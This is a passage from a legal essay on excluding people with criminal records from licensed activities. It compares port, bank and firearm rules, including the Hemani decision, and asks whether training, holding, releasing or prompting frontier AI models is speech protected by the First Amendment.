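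An applicant who receives a preliminary refusal can appeal, ask for a waiver, or do both. If she has a listed offence, she can appeal on the ground that the record is wrong, or admit the offence and seek a waiver by arguing that she is not a threat. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for waiver of criminal offenses, immigration status, or mental capacity standards* (2022), TSA considers the circumstances of the offence, any restitution and anything else that suggests she is safe. It should answer within 60 days but can take longer for good cause. If it refuses, she can seek review, first by an administrative law judge.

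TSA can waive most of the offences on the "permanent" list, including murder, but not espionage, sedition, treason, terrorism or conspiracy to commit any of them. Attempts at these crimes are listed in a separate entry that TSA can waive. As the rule is worded, an applicant can therefore ask for a waiver for attempted espionage but not for conspiracy to commit it.

The wording of the port rules can also give an applicant a due process argument under *Vlandis*. The text reproduced by J. J. Keller (2023), a compliance publisher, provides that TSA "determines that an applicant poses a security threat" if she has a listed conviction, rather than simply barring her. For most offences, the waiver lets her show otherwise. For the four that TSA cannot waive, the rule treats the conviction as conclusive proof that she is a threat today, though few judges would object to presuming this of a convicted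 terrorist.

### Banks

Section 19 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act bars anyone convicted of a crime of dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering from working for, owning or controlling an insured bank without written consent from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The bar also applies to anyone who entered a pretrial diversion programme for such a crime, which usually lets a defendant avoid conviction by meeting conditions. Knowingly violating the bar can bring a fine of up to $1 million a day and up to five years in prison.

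In December 2022 Congress relaxed the bar through the Fair Hiring in Banking Act. Most offences no longer count once seven years have passed since the offence or, for someone who went to prison, five years since release. People who were 21 or younger at the time of the offence can qualify 30 months after sentencing, and many minor offences now stop counting sooner or do not count at all. The seven-year and five-year limits do not apply to a list of serious financial crimes, for which the FDIC generally cannot consent during the first ten years unless the sentencing court approves. The founder could now work at a bank without the FDIC's consent unless her fraud affected a financial institution.

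The port and bank rules use the same numbers but combine them in opposite ways. Suppose a man commits robbery, is convicted two years later and then spends eight years in prison. He cannot get a port credential without a waiver until 15 years after the crime, because both periods must have ended. If robbery counts as a crime of dishonesty, the bank bar ends after seven years, while he is still in prison. Congress reused for banks the seven-year figure that Blumstein and Nakamura had questioned for ports, though it falls within the range of their own results for young people.

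When someone still needs consent, the 2022 law requires the FDIC to assess her individually, considering factors that include her age when she offended, her rehabilitation and how the offence relates to the job. If the FDIC refuses consent, she can request a hearing.

| Regime | Main excluded classes | Duration | Waiver | Appeal | Does anyone judge individual danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | People with serious convictions or indictments, unlawful drug users, some non-citizens, people with terrorist links | Permanent for convictions; otherwise mostly while the status lasts | None | Written appeal within 180 days, then court | Not for listed classes; sometimes for others |
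| Explosives | Much the same, with most non-citizens who lack permanent residence | Permanent for most convictions; otherwise mostly while the status lasts | Yes, if danger to the public is unlikely | Hearing, then a federal appeals court | Only on an application for relief |
| Port credentials | People with listed felonies, some immigration statuses or some mental health findings | Permanent, or seven years from conviction and five from release | Yes, except for espionage, sedition, treason and terrorism | Appeal to TSA, then court; further review if TSA refuses a waiver | On a waiver request, or when TSA uses its discretion |
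| Bank work | People with convictions or diversion for dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering | Usually up to seven years from the offence or five from release; longer for listed crimes | Yes, by FDIC consent | Hearing after refusal | Yes, as a risk to the bank, when someone seeks consent |

### What a waiver does to the decision

In the three regimes that have a waiver, officials judge an applicant individually only after the class rule has excluded her and she has asked for a waiver. This saves a great deal of work when millions of people apply, because TSA does not have to make that judgment about port workers with no relevant record, but it saves very little with 40 AI developers.

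The time limit also shifts the burden of proof. Suppose two port workers have robbery convictions, one from six years ago and the other from eight, and both left prison more than five years ago. The first is in the excluded class, so TSA may grant him a waiver only if it determines that he does not pose a security threat. The second is outside the class, so TSA can refuse him on the basis of its own analysis only if it determines that he does pose one. If both files are inconclusive, TSA cannot grant the first man a waiver and cannot refuse the second on that basis, although the evidence about them may be almost identical.

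Waivers bring back some of the discretion that a class rule was supposed to remove. TSA, the FDIC and the Attorney General "may" grant relief, so members of the class face a may-issue law even though the law is definite for everyone else. An official who dislikes an applicant cannot put her in the class, but if she is already in it, he can reject her evidence of rehabilitation as unconvincing. A legislature can reduce this risk by requiring written reasons and an independent appeal, or by providing that officials "shall" grant a waiver to an applicant who proves certain facts.

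A waiver helps only the people who apply for it. In the worked example, the examiner who is right 80 percent of the time would clear 376 of the 470 harmless class members if they all applied. If only 40 percent applied, because the others could not afford to wait or did not understand the letter, she would clear about 150 and the law would still exclude the other 320. The National Employment Law Project (2009), which campaigns for workers with criminal records, called port waivers and appeals a "lifeline" to the jobs of over 30,000 workers, but complained that major delays at TSA had left people jobless. Its figure combines waivers with appeals, so it is unclear how many of these workers really had a disqualifying record.

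A frontier developer could easily afford the lawyers, but delay could hurt it too if its rivals were training new models while it waited. The statute could reduce that risk by setting a firm deadline and granting the waiver automatically if officials missed it, though a legislature worried about catastrophe would probably prefer automatic denial.

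## Firearm licensing and the Hemani decision

The Second Amendment gives people barred from having guns a much stronger claim than people barred from port work or banking have. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the amendment gives individuals, not only militia members, the right to keep a working gun at home for self-defence.

Section 922(g) of title 18 bars nine classes of people from possessing a gun, including anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The founder would almost certainly belong to that class, because courts have mostly refused to extend Congress's exception for antitrust and similar business offences to fraud. In *Heller*, the Supreme Court called bans on gun possession by "felons and the mentally ill" presumptively lawful, with hardly any explanation, and judges still disagree about how much that remark settled.

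### The historical test

*Bruen*, which struck down New York's "proper cause" rule in 2022, also set the test for later Second Amendment cases. If the amendment's text covers what someone wants to do, the Constitution presumptively protects it. The government must then show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. The old law it cites should be comparable to the new one in why and how it burdens people, but need not be identical.

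Under this test, a government cannot justify an exclusion just by showing that it prevents crime, so the studies of reoffending and refused gun sales described earlier are not formally part of the analysis.

A strict reading of *Bruen*'s historical test might have invalidated every modern permit system, because early American governments rarely required ordinary citizens to get a permit before buying a gun. In footnote 9, however, the Court said that nothing in its opinion cast doubt on shall-issue licences. It reasoned that background checks and safety courses seemed designed only to ensure that the people carrying guns were law-abiding and responsible. It left open challenges to systems whose long waits or exorbitant fees stop ordinary people from carrying guns. Because the footnote cited no historical licensing law, lower courts had to decide whether shall-issue licences were exempt from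 the historical test or merely likely to pass it.

### Maryland's handgun licence

Maryland requires most people to get a licence before they can buy a handgun. An applicant must be at least 21, take a four-hour safety course and submit fingerprints for a background check, and the state police have up to 30 days to decide. Each handgun purchase then requires another check and a seven-day wait.

In November 2023, a panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, ruled two to one for a gun-rights group and several other challengers in *Maryland Shall Issue v. Moore*. Judge Richardson treated the wait of up to 30 days as a burden on the right, since someone who wants a gun for protection may need it during that time. Maryland relied on early laws that disarmed groups whom legislatures considered dangerous. Richardson replied that those laws restricted only those groups,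 whereas Maryland temporarily kept handguns from the whole population to identify the few people who were dangerous. He found no tradition of making everyone wait until the state had cleared them. On this reasoning, an outright ban on an excluded class can be easier to defend than the background check that enforces it.

The full court reversed in August 2024 by 14 votes to 2. Judge Keenan, who had dissented from the panel's decision, wrote for the majority. She read footnote 9 to mean that a shall-issue licence presumptively does not infringe the right, so the state needs no historical evidence unless a challenger first shows that the system denies people guns in practice. A temporary wait while officials apply objective conditions did not show this. Every shall-issue law involves some delay, so if delay were enough, all the laws the Supreme Court had deliberately protected would be unconstitutional.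 Richardson objected that a footnote about laws the Court had not reviewed could not relieve Maryland of its burden of proof. His reading is more faithful to the historical test, but it gives footnote 9 almost no effect. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2025.

### Objecting to screening and objecting to the class

The Maryland challengers complained that they had to prove they were outside an excluded class, not that the state had put them in one. Screening burdens every applicant, including those who pass, and an AI developer with a clean record could make the same complaint about handing over its shareholder register.

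The founder objects to the exclusion of people with fraud convictions. She would not mind a five-second background check that did not disqualify them.

A challenger can win on one objection without winning on the other. If the panel's decision had stood, Maryland would have lost its licensing requirement, but it would still have been a crime for people with felony convictions to keep a gun. If a court instead removed old fraud convictions from the list of disqualifications, the licence and the background check would remain, but officials would no longer screen for those convictions.

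Courts have been less receptive to the objection to screening. In April 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge to New Jersey's permit system (Duke Center for Firearms Law, 2026). Challengers have done better against delays that do no screening. In *Ortega v. Grisham* (2025), a Tenth Circuit panel held that New Mexico's seven-day waiting period was probably unconstitutional because it continued even after a buyer had passed the background check. Gun buyers in Maine brought a similar complaint to the Supreme Court in August 2026 (Duke Center for Firearms Law, *SCOTUS Gun Watch 10/13/2026*, 2026).

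### Rahimi and the judicial finding of a threat

In December 2019, Zackey Rahimi dragged his girlfriend back to his car in a Texas parking lot and fired a gun as she escaped. A state court issued a restraining order against him after finding that he had committed family violence and was likely to do so again. Police found guns in his home while the order was in force, and prosecutors charged him under the part of section 922(g) that covers people subject to such orders.

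Eight justices upheld that provision in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024). They relied on old surety laws, under which a magistrate could make a person who threatened violence post a bond, and on laws that punished people for menacing others with weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, these laws supported temporarily disarming someone who clearly threatens another person with violence. A judge had found that Rahimi was such a threat, and he would lose his guns only as long as the order lasted.

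A permanent ban on everyone with a felony conviction has neither of these features, so its opponents often cite *Rahimi*. But the Court did not say that every ban must have them. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that he was not ruling out bans on "categories of persons thought by a legislature to present a special danger of misuse". He also rejected the government's claim that it could disarm anyone who was not "responsible", because the word was too vague. A ban therefore seems more likely to survive a legal challenge if it covers a specific class than if it relies on a loose standard of character.

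### Hemani's case

Federal agents suspected Ali Hemani, a dual citizen of the United States and Pakistan, of involvement in terrorism and searched his family's home in Texas. Dixon's *Case Summary* (2026) reports that Hemani handed over a gun, told the agents there was marijuana in the house and said he used it about every other day. Prosecutors charged him with possessing a gun as an "unlawful user" of a controlled substance, which carries up to 15 years in prison, but brought no terrorism charge. The agents had also found cocaine, but the government relied only on the marijuana, as the law professor Eric Ruben notes in the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Hemani Is Not the End of Drug-and-Gun Litigation* (2026).

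The trial court dismissed the charge. Both sides then asked the Fifth Circuit to affirm quickly so that the case could go to the Supreme Court. The docket in *United States, Petitioner v. Ali Danial Hemani* (2025) shows that the appeals court did so in January 2025 and that the Supreme Court agreed that October to hear the case. Nobody had yet proved anything about Hemani's drug use beyond what he had told the agents.

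The government defended the statute in its broadest form, in effect asking the Court to approve a pure excluded class. It argued that the ban takes effect automatically when someone becomes an unlawful user of any controlled substance and lasts until he stops, regardless of the drug, the amount or its effect on him. Justice Gorsuch remarked, in a passage that The New Republic quotes, that to the government it also did not matter why he kept a gun "or how safely he does so". Under the government's theory, a husband who regularly took his wife's prescription sleeping pills could not keep a gun.

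All nine justices ruled for Hemani on June 18, 2026, and seven of them joined Gorsuch's opinion. The government had compared the ban to old laws that let courts jail "habitual drunkards" as vagrants, commit them to institutions or make them post a bond for good behaviour. The majority held that these laws "targeted different kinds of people, for different purposes, and operated in different ways" (quoted by Stephen Halbrook in a post republished by Spill).

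A habitual drunkard was someone drunk so often that he could not reason normally or run his own affairs. Regular drinking was not enough. Gorsuch mentioned that John Adams reportedly started the day with hard cider and Thomas Jefferson was said to drink several glasses of wine at night, and nobody would have called either man a habitual drunkard for it. The government could not show that Hemani resembled a habitual drunkard because it had no evidence of how much marijuana he used, how strong it was or how it affected him.

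The laws also differed in purpose. Congress disarmed drug users to prevent violence, whereas vagrancy laws dealt with people who would not work, and commitment laws protected drunkards and their families from ruin. The surety laws the government cited differed from those in *Rahimi* because they targeted scandalous behaviour, such as public swearing and visiting brothels. Mocsary and Kopel (2026) note in their post *Fiddlers, Drunkards, Marijuana, and the Second Amendment* that the vagrancy laws also covered fiddlers and stubborn servants. By the government's logic, Congress could have disarmed them too. Mocsary and Kopel had filed a brief against the government, but the Court made much the same point.

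The old laws also gave people more procedural protection. A vagrant had a criminal trial, and a drunkard's family or neighbours had to go to a court or magistrate before he lost his liberty. Gorsuch wrote that a marijuana user loses his right to a gun "without any pre-deprivation process".

The founder would find this last part of the opinion most attractive, but it does not overrule *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe*, where the Court refused a hearing on a fact that the statute made irrelevant. The missing hearing counted against the government in *Hemani* because the government chose laws that provided hearings as its historical model. If it had found an accepted tradition of disarming a similar group automatically, the lack of a hearing might have mattered much less. Ruben notes that the government has used other historical sources in similar cases but chose not to brief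 them in this one.

Gorsuch also made two criticisms that relied little on eighteenth-century history. First, Congress had borrowed the list of drugs from the Controlled Substances Act, which restricts drugs for many reasons unrelated to violence. Second, the federal government was relaxing its own treatment of marijuana, which most states had legalized in some form. He wrote that this left the government "awkwardly positioned" to call millions of regular users unusually dangerous.

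The separate opinions show that the justices agreed on little beyond the result. Justice Thomas joined Gorsuch but doubted that Congress's power over interstate commerce lets it ban mere possession of a gun. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor also joined Gorsuch but called for a return to the older approach, in which courts weigh the government's reasons against the burden on the right. Justices Alito and Kagan agreed only with the outcome. They would have said only that regular marijuana use is too different from habitual drunkenness.

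### Does Hemani require proof about each person?

Some commentators read *Hemani* as requiring the government to prove each gun owner dangerous before disarming him. The law firm Spencer Fane titled its analysis "Status is not dangerousness", although it also sets out the limits of the decision. Parts of the opinion do suggest such a requirement. The majority worried that a power to disarm any group by calling it dangerous could "quickly swallow" the Second Amendment.

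The actual holding is much narrower. The government loses if it relies on regular marijuana use and the "habitual drunkard" laws and offers nothing more. The Court left several other arguments open, and only one of them clearly requires proof about the individual:

- The government could prove that a particular person's drug use makes him dangerous.
- It could prove that a particular drug always makes its users dangerous.
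- It could prosecute addicts, or people who are intoxicated while they have a gun. The Court did not address either group.
- Congress could pass what the Court called "prophylactic laws", after determining that users of a certain drug pose a special risk of misusing guns.

A prophylactic law could be ordinary class screening. If Congress studied the drug PCP and then banned its users from having guns, a prosecutor might have to prove only that the defendant used PCP and had a gun.

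It is uncertain how much evidence such a law would need, and the answer could depend on whether courts apply the word "always" or the phrase "a special risk". The class in the earlier worked example surely posed a special risk, but most of its members were harmless, so it would fail a test of "always", as would nearly any class a legislature might choose. "Always" seems to concern what prosecutors could prove under the existing statute, while "a special risk" seems to concern what Congress could do in a new one. Since the Court said only that it was not addressing such new laws, a lower court could still demand strong evidence for them.

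The justices dealt with a batch of similar cases 11 days later, as the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 7/27/2026* (2026) reports. They told a lower court to reconsider the case of a man who sometimes used marijuana but was not intoxicated when he had his gun. They refused to hear an appeal from another man who was under the influence when he had his. Refusing to hear a case decides nothing about the law, but these outcomes fit a narrow reading of *Hemani*.

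New York is the most instructive example for licensing laws. It denies gun licences to anyone who is an unlawful drug user under federal law, but lets refused applicants go to court. Ruben suggests that this may allow a more individual assessment, "at least in theory". It would do so only if the judge may consider whether the applicant is dangerous, because a review limited to whether he uses marijuana would leave the exclusion as automatic as the one in *Hemani*.

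### The split over felony convictions

The ban on people with felony convictions is a harder case for both sides. It requires no finding of present danger and usually lasts for life, which makes it look worse than the ban on drug users. But everyone in the class was convicted at trial or pleaded guilty, so they have had some of the procedure that was missing in *Hemani*. That procedure established what they did but not whether they are still dangerous. The majority in *Hemani* said it was not disturbing the felony ban, and Alito and Kagan stressed the same point.

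Federal appeals courts have disagreed for years about the federal ban on gun possession by felons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Circuit Split on Constitutionality of Federal Felon-in-Possession Prohibition Persists* (2026). Legis1, a news service that covers Congress, lists the Fourth, Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits as upholding the ban for everyone it covers. The full Ninth Circuit did the same in *United States v. Duarte* (2025). The Third, Fifth, Sixth and District of Columbia Circuits let individuals argue that the ban is unconstitutional as applied to them.

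Courts that uphold the ban for all felons rely partly on *Heller*'s remark about felons. They also point out that early American law punished many felonies with death, a harsher penalty than losing one's guns for life. In *United States v. Jackson*, the Eighth Circuit added that early legislatures had disarmed whole groups, including religious minorities, Native Americans and people who refused to swear loyalty. Several of these laws would plainly be unconstitutional today, but they do show legislatures acting by class. However, people who refused the oath could often get their guns back by taking it, which worked rather like a waiver.

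The Sixth Circuit took a middle position in *United States v. Williams* (2024). It accepted that a legislature may disarm a class it believes to be dangerous, so long as members get a chance to show that they are not. In effect, the court read into the statute a waiver that judges can grant. Members bear the burden of proof, and someone with a record of armed robbery, as Williams had, will hardly ever meet it. The court thought that some crimes, such as tax fraud, are much weaker evidence that a person is physically dangerous.

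The disagreement produces opposite results for people with very similar records:

| Person | Disqualifying conviction | Court | Could the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan Range | False statement to get food stamps | Third Circuit, 2024 | No |
| Melynda Vincent | Bank fraud over a $498 cheque | Tenth Circuit, 2025 | Yes |
| Michael Zherka | Conspiracy involving false statements to a bank and a false tax return | Second Circuit, 2025 | Yes |
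| Edward Cockerham | Unpaid child support | Fifth Circuit, 2025 | No |
| Robert Fooks | Contempt of court linked to unpaid child support | Supreme Court of Maryland, 2025 | Yes, under a state ban |
| Charles Hembree | Possession of methamphetamine | Fifth Circuit, 2026 | No |

If the founder wanted a gun, she would have a good argument in Philadelphia, where *Range* is binding, though her fraud was much larger than Range's. She would have almost no argument in Denver, where *Vincent* applies.

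Cockerham's case shows that a court can hear a challenge from one person without deciding whether he is dangerous. He had served five years of probation and repaid his debt before police found him with a gun. AmmoLand's *The Supreme Court's Sneaky-Important 2A Ruling is a Big Win* (2026) recounts that the government compared his crime to theft. Judge Ho answered that early American courts released debtors once they had paid, so history did not support disarming him. AmmoLand, a gun-rights outlet, acknowledges that Cockerham also faced unproven allegations of assault, domestic violence and stalking, but Ho based his reasoning on the debt. In effect, the Fifth Circuit narrowed the class to exclude people whose only felony was failing to pay a debt they have since repaid, without assessing Cockerham himself.

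Fooks had no felony conviction and no record of violence, according to WBOC's *U.S. Supreme Court denies Wicomico County man's petition against Maryland gun law*. But Maryland bars anyone sentenced to more than two years for a common-law crime, and he had received just over four. He argued unsuccessfully that the length of a sentence is weak evidence of whether someone is dangerous.

### The Supreme Court's refusals in 2026

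The Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to settle the matter. In February it declined to hear Fooks's case. The gun-rights site Bearing Arms (2026) reported that on June 8 the Court also refused the government's request to review Cockerham's case, so the ruling in his favor stands in the three states of the Fifth Circuit.

The government tried again with Hembree, who had only one earlier felony. The Department of Justice (2026) filed its petition in April, and the case looked like a natural choice because both the government and many convicted people were asking for an answer. The Court refused it on October 5, as *Feds Tried to Disarm Him, but SCOTUS Just Said No* (Charles, 2026) reported.

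On October 13 the Court turned down 13 more gun cases, eight of which challenged the federal felony ban. One of them, from the Tenth Circuit, raised a possible conflict with *Hemani*, according to *Justices Decline Review Of Gun Ban For Cannabis Felony* (Quinlan, 2026). The Court turned down another 15 on November 16, including 12 challenges to federal or state felony bans (Duke Center for Firearms Law, *SCOTUS Gun Watch 11/16/2026*, 2026). The justices had ten more such cases listed for their private conference on December 4, with orders due on December 7.

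These refusals set no precedent, and they do not imply that the Court approves of the ban, since they leave the government's losses in place as well as its victories. In comments published by AmmoLand, the lawyer Mark Smith speculates that the justices would rather use their political capital on cases involving law-abiding gun owners than on those involving criminal defendants. His guess is reasonable, since the Court agreed to hear two challenges to bans on AR-15 rifles.

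Congress could reduce the pressure by funding a waiver that already exists. Federal law lets the Attorney General restore a person's gun rights if he is unlikely to endanger the public, a standard much like that of the explosives waiver. Congress stopped funding the processing of individual applications in 1992, but in 2025 the Justice Department began to revive the programme on its own. If the revival succeeds, the government could argue that an excluded person should apply for a waiver before asking a court to redefine the class.

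### What depends on the right to a gun

Hemani won without producing evidence that he was harmless, while the methadone patients in *Beazer* lost even though they had persuaded the trial judge that many of them were fit for work. The outcomes differed mainly because the Second Amendment shifted the burden of proof to the government in Hemani's case and limited the kind of evidence it could use. An applicant for an AI licence gets neither advantage unless she can rely on a comparable right, and whether training a model is protected speech is a separate question.

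The historical test would be hard to apply to AI training in any case. Nobody in 1791 regulated anything much like it, and if courts struck down every restriction without an old equivalent, governments could not license any new technology.

Footnote 9 applies more broadly because its requirement of objective standards comes from free speech cases. If training were protected, the government could cite the footnote to defend a quick check against a definite list, and a developer could cite it to challenge long delays or excessive fees. Neither the footnote nor the Maryland decision would settle whether old fraud convictions belong on the list, since the losing challengers in Maryland objected to the screening itself.

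Gorsuch's complaint about the borrowed drug list is sound advice for any legislature, because a list that Congress made for one purpose may be a poor guide to a different kind of danger. An AI statute could easily repeat the mistake by excluding everyone on an existing government blacklist. In an ordinary equal protection case, though, a court would probably tolerate that mistake. It would probably also tolerate the government's inconsistency about marijuana, since the Transit Authority's ban in *Beazer* survived even though the Authority was inconsistent too.

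Thomas's argument about the commerce power would apply to any federal licence, whatever right the applicant claims. But it would help a frontier developer very little, because he objects to Congress regulating mere possession, and a commercial training run is economic activity.

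## Whether training an AI model is constitutionally protected

If training a frontier model is only a business activity, the founder's exclusion faces the same lenient rational basis test that the methadone ban passed in *Beazer*. If training is speech, the burden moves to the government, which must offer evidence for its reason and explain why a narrower rule would not work. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts buffer zone around abortion clinics and held that a state cannot justify a burden on speech by showing "simply that the chosen route is easier". If training is speech, then, the government could not defend the exclusion just by showing that a blanket ban is easier, the argument that largely won *Beazer* for the Transit Authority.

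The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, let alone whether a training run is. "Training" is also used loosely to cover writing code, running it on chips, keeping the weights, releasing the model and answering users. The free-speech claim is much stronger for some of these activities than for others.

### The code cases

Most of the arguments go back to Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote as a doctoral student at Berkeley. In the 1990s federal rules required a licence to export encryption software, and posting it online counted as exporting it. Officials decided case by case whether publication was consistent with national security. They had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. Courts could not review a refusal.

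In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the code kept its protection even though it could also run a machine. But the majority added that not all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code. Judge Nelson, dissenting, called encryption code a building tool and thought most people who wanted it had no interest in discussing it.

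Lawyers still cite the panel's opinion, but it is not binding law. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, in an order also titled *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). The rehearing never happened because the dispute became moot.

The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) remains binding in that circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. Export rules let him send the printed textbook chapter containing such code abroad, but not an electronic copy. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read either. Under the decision, courts consider what the code can do at a later step, when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The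 court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

A year later, in *Universal v Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. It applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that the law targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. The court added that a programmer may be speaking when showing code to another programmer, but never when giving commands to a computer.

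The newest appeals court ruling, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), is the least helpful to developers. Defense Distributed publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, and New Jersey made it a crime to distribute them to anyone in the state who is not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. The court held that the First Amendment covers code only if the challenger shows that the particular use the law burdens communicates ideas. Judge Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to music because a score has no purely functional use. She noted that kicking someone in the shins communicates very well what a kick is, but nobody has a right to do it. The company lost because its complaint contained too little about what its files expressed, and it had declined an earlier chance to add more detail.

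The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". The Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). Such an order usually means at least one justice was interested, but most petitions that reach this stage still fail.

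### Writing the training code

Engineers write training code in ordinary programming languages, discuss it with colleagues and teach it in graduate courses. In their study of AI licensing, Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, and *Junger* supports their conclusion. Under the Third Circuit's test, a company that keeps its code secret would have more difficulty claiming this protection, because it would have to identify someone to whom the code communicates an idea.

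However, this stage matters least to an excluded developer. The founder could still write the code, publish it and lecture about it without a training licence, which she would need only to run the code at a very large scale.

### Running the training

The best argument for protecting a training run is that the First Amendment protects making speech as well as publishing it. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case about violent video games, the Court said that it makes no difference whether a law restricts creating, distributing or consuming speech. On this view, chips are to a developer what paper and ink are to a newspaper. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) adds that a developer makes editorial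 choices, as a newspaper editor does, when it selects training data and decides how the model should behave.

But a training run consists of chips executing instructions for months, which in *Corley*'s terms is communication with a computer. The Second Circuit had already decided a similar point in *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000). A company sold software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and encouraged them to follow its signals mechanically. The court held that the First Amendment did not excuse the company from registering with the federal futures regulator. The registration statute lets the regulator refuse people convicted of felony fraud in the previous ten years. Nobody in *Vartuli* contested that rule, but Congress has already attached a very similar exclusion to the founder's to a permit for selling software.

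The comparison with ink also works only if a model produces nothing but speech. Models now write and run programs, operate other software and break into networks, and a government might want to license their training because of those abilities alone. Even the *Bernstein* panel accepted that a newspaper cannot treat an ordinary building permit for its printing plant as censorship. A permit for every training run above 10^26 operations looks to me more like that building permit than like the encryption rules. The analogy is weakened by the fact that everyone needs building permits, whereas a training licence would apply to a handful of companies whose best-known products are chatbots.

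A court would therefore probably treat the training run as conduct. If it thought the effect on speech was substantial enough to trigger First Amendment review, it would most likely apply intermediate scrutiny. Developers' choices about which opinions a model expresses could receive stronger protection, but a rule about who may use 100,000 chips does not regulate those choices.

### Holding the weights

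In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court held that a man could not be punished for keeping obscene films at home, because the Constitution protects a right to receive information. Barthold cites the case in support of protecting AI outputs, and a developer could use it to defend possessing model weights. But he concedes that *Stanley* also rests on the privacy of the home, which gives little help to a company with a data centre.

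Mark and Scher think a model's weights are probably unprotected. A large model has trillions of them, and people do not express ideas by discussing individual weights. Weights are instructions to a machine, so Mark and Scher compare them to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. In fact, the panel left that question open, and the court in *Corley* presumed that even object code can be speech between programmers. The comparison still seems fair. Researchers study weights to find out how models work, but this supports a right to share them more than a right to own them.

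Possession of the model would still matter to a developer that loses its licence after training. If the authority ordered the developer to delete a finished model, a judge might take its speech claim more seriously than one made before training began, because the order would destroy a model that people were already using to get answers.

### Releasing the model

A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download has a better First Amendment claim than one that keeps them and sells access online. A university laboratory that releases weights so that other scientists can examine them is doing roughly what Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle, and it could probably satisfy even the Third Circuit's test. Mark and Scher expect courts to see a licence requirement for release as a prior restraint if the First Amendment covers the model.

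The government would answer that most people download a model to use it, just as most people wanted the DVD program to unlock films. In *Corley*, the court let Congress ban that program's publication because of its function, even though some readers could learn from it. A developer that sells access through a website does not share the model's weights, so its claim depends on the outputs.

*Bernstein* is relevant to the export controls that stopped Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June. Like the encryption rules in that case, those controls were exempt from ordinary judicial review, an exemption the 1999 panel treated as one of the encryption rules' main defects. If a court held that releasing a model is speech, Anthropic would have a much stronger objection to similar controls than any based on the cost to its business.

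### Producing outputs

Barthold makes two arguments for protecting outputs, and the better one rests on the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a federal law let the Post Office hold back a Chinese magazine unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it burdened the addressee's right to read what he liked. Barthold asks how Americans could have a right to receive a foreign government's propaganda but not text from a language model.

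His other argument rests on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Court said that social media platforms engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. Barthold thinks developers do the same when they choose data and set guardrails. But the Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, and it expressly did not address feeds that only respond to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett doubted that a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI tool. Barthold calls that view legally wrong and unworkable. I think Barrett's doubt is a serious problem for the editorial argument, because developers are often surprised by what their models write.

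Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that when a model produces text, nobody with free-speech rights is communicating. He is worried about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a pandemic virus. Laws meant to prevent this will have to restrict what models produce, and he thinks the most effective of them would struggle under the strictest constitutional tests. That legal risk is a reason to hope that outputs are unprotected, but it doesn't show that they are, so his case depends on the claim that no one with free-speech rights is speaking.

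Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, largely avoids that question by arguing that a restriction on AI can raise serious free-speech issues if it affects human speakers or readers, whether or not the software has rights. Mark and Scher similarly treat a model as a tool that amplifies its user's speech. But when a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide, a federal judge in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, writing that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed that ruling.

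Barthold and Sunstein seem right that a government could not simply dictate what models may tell people about politics. But the founder must also show that the public's right to read outputs gives her a right to train. Barthold draws that link from *Smith v. California* (1959), where the Court reasoned that a burden on a bookseller becomes a burden on his readers. But any law that closes a bookshop reduces what people can read. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close an adult bookshop that was being used for prostitution, and it applied no First Amendment scrutiny because the law was aimed at prostitution, not books. An exclusion for fraud is similarly aimed at dishonesty. Unlike the bookseller in *Arcara*, though, who could open another shop, the founder could not train a frontier model anywhere in the country.

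### Licensing speech in advance

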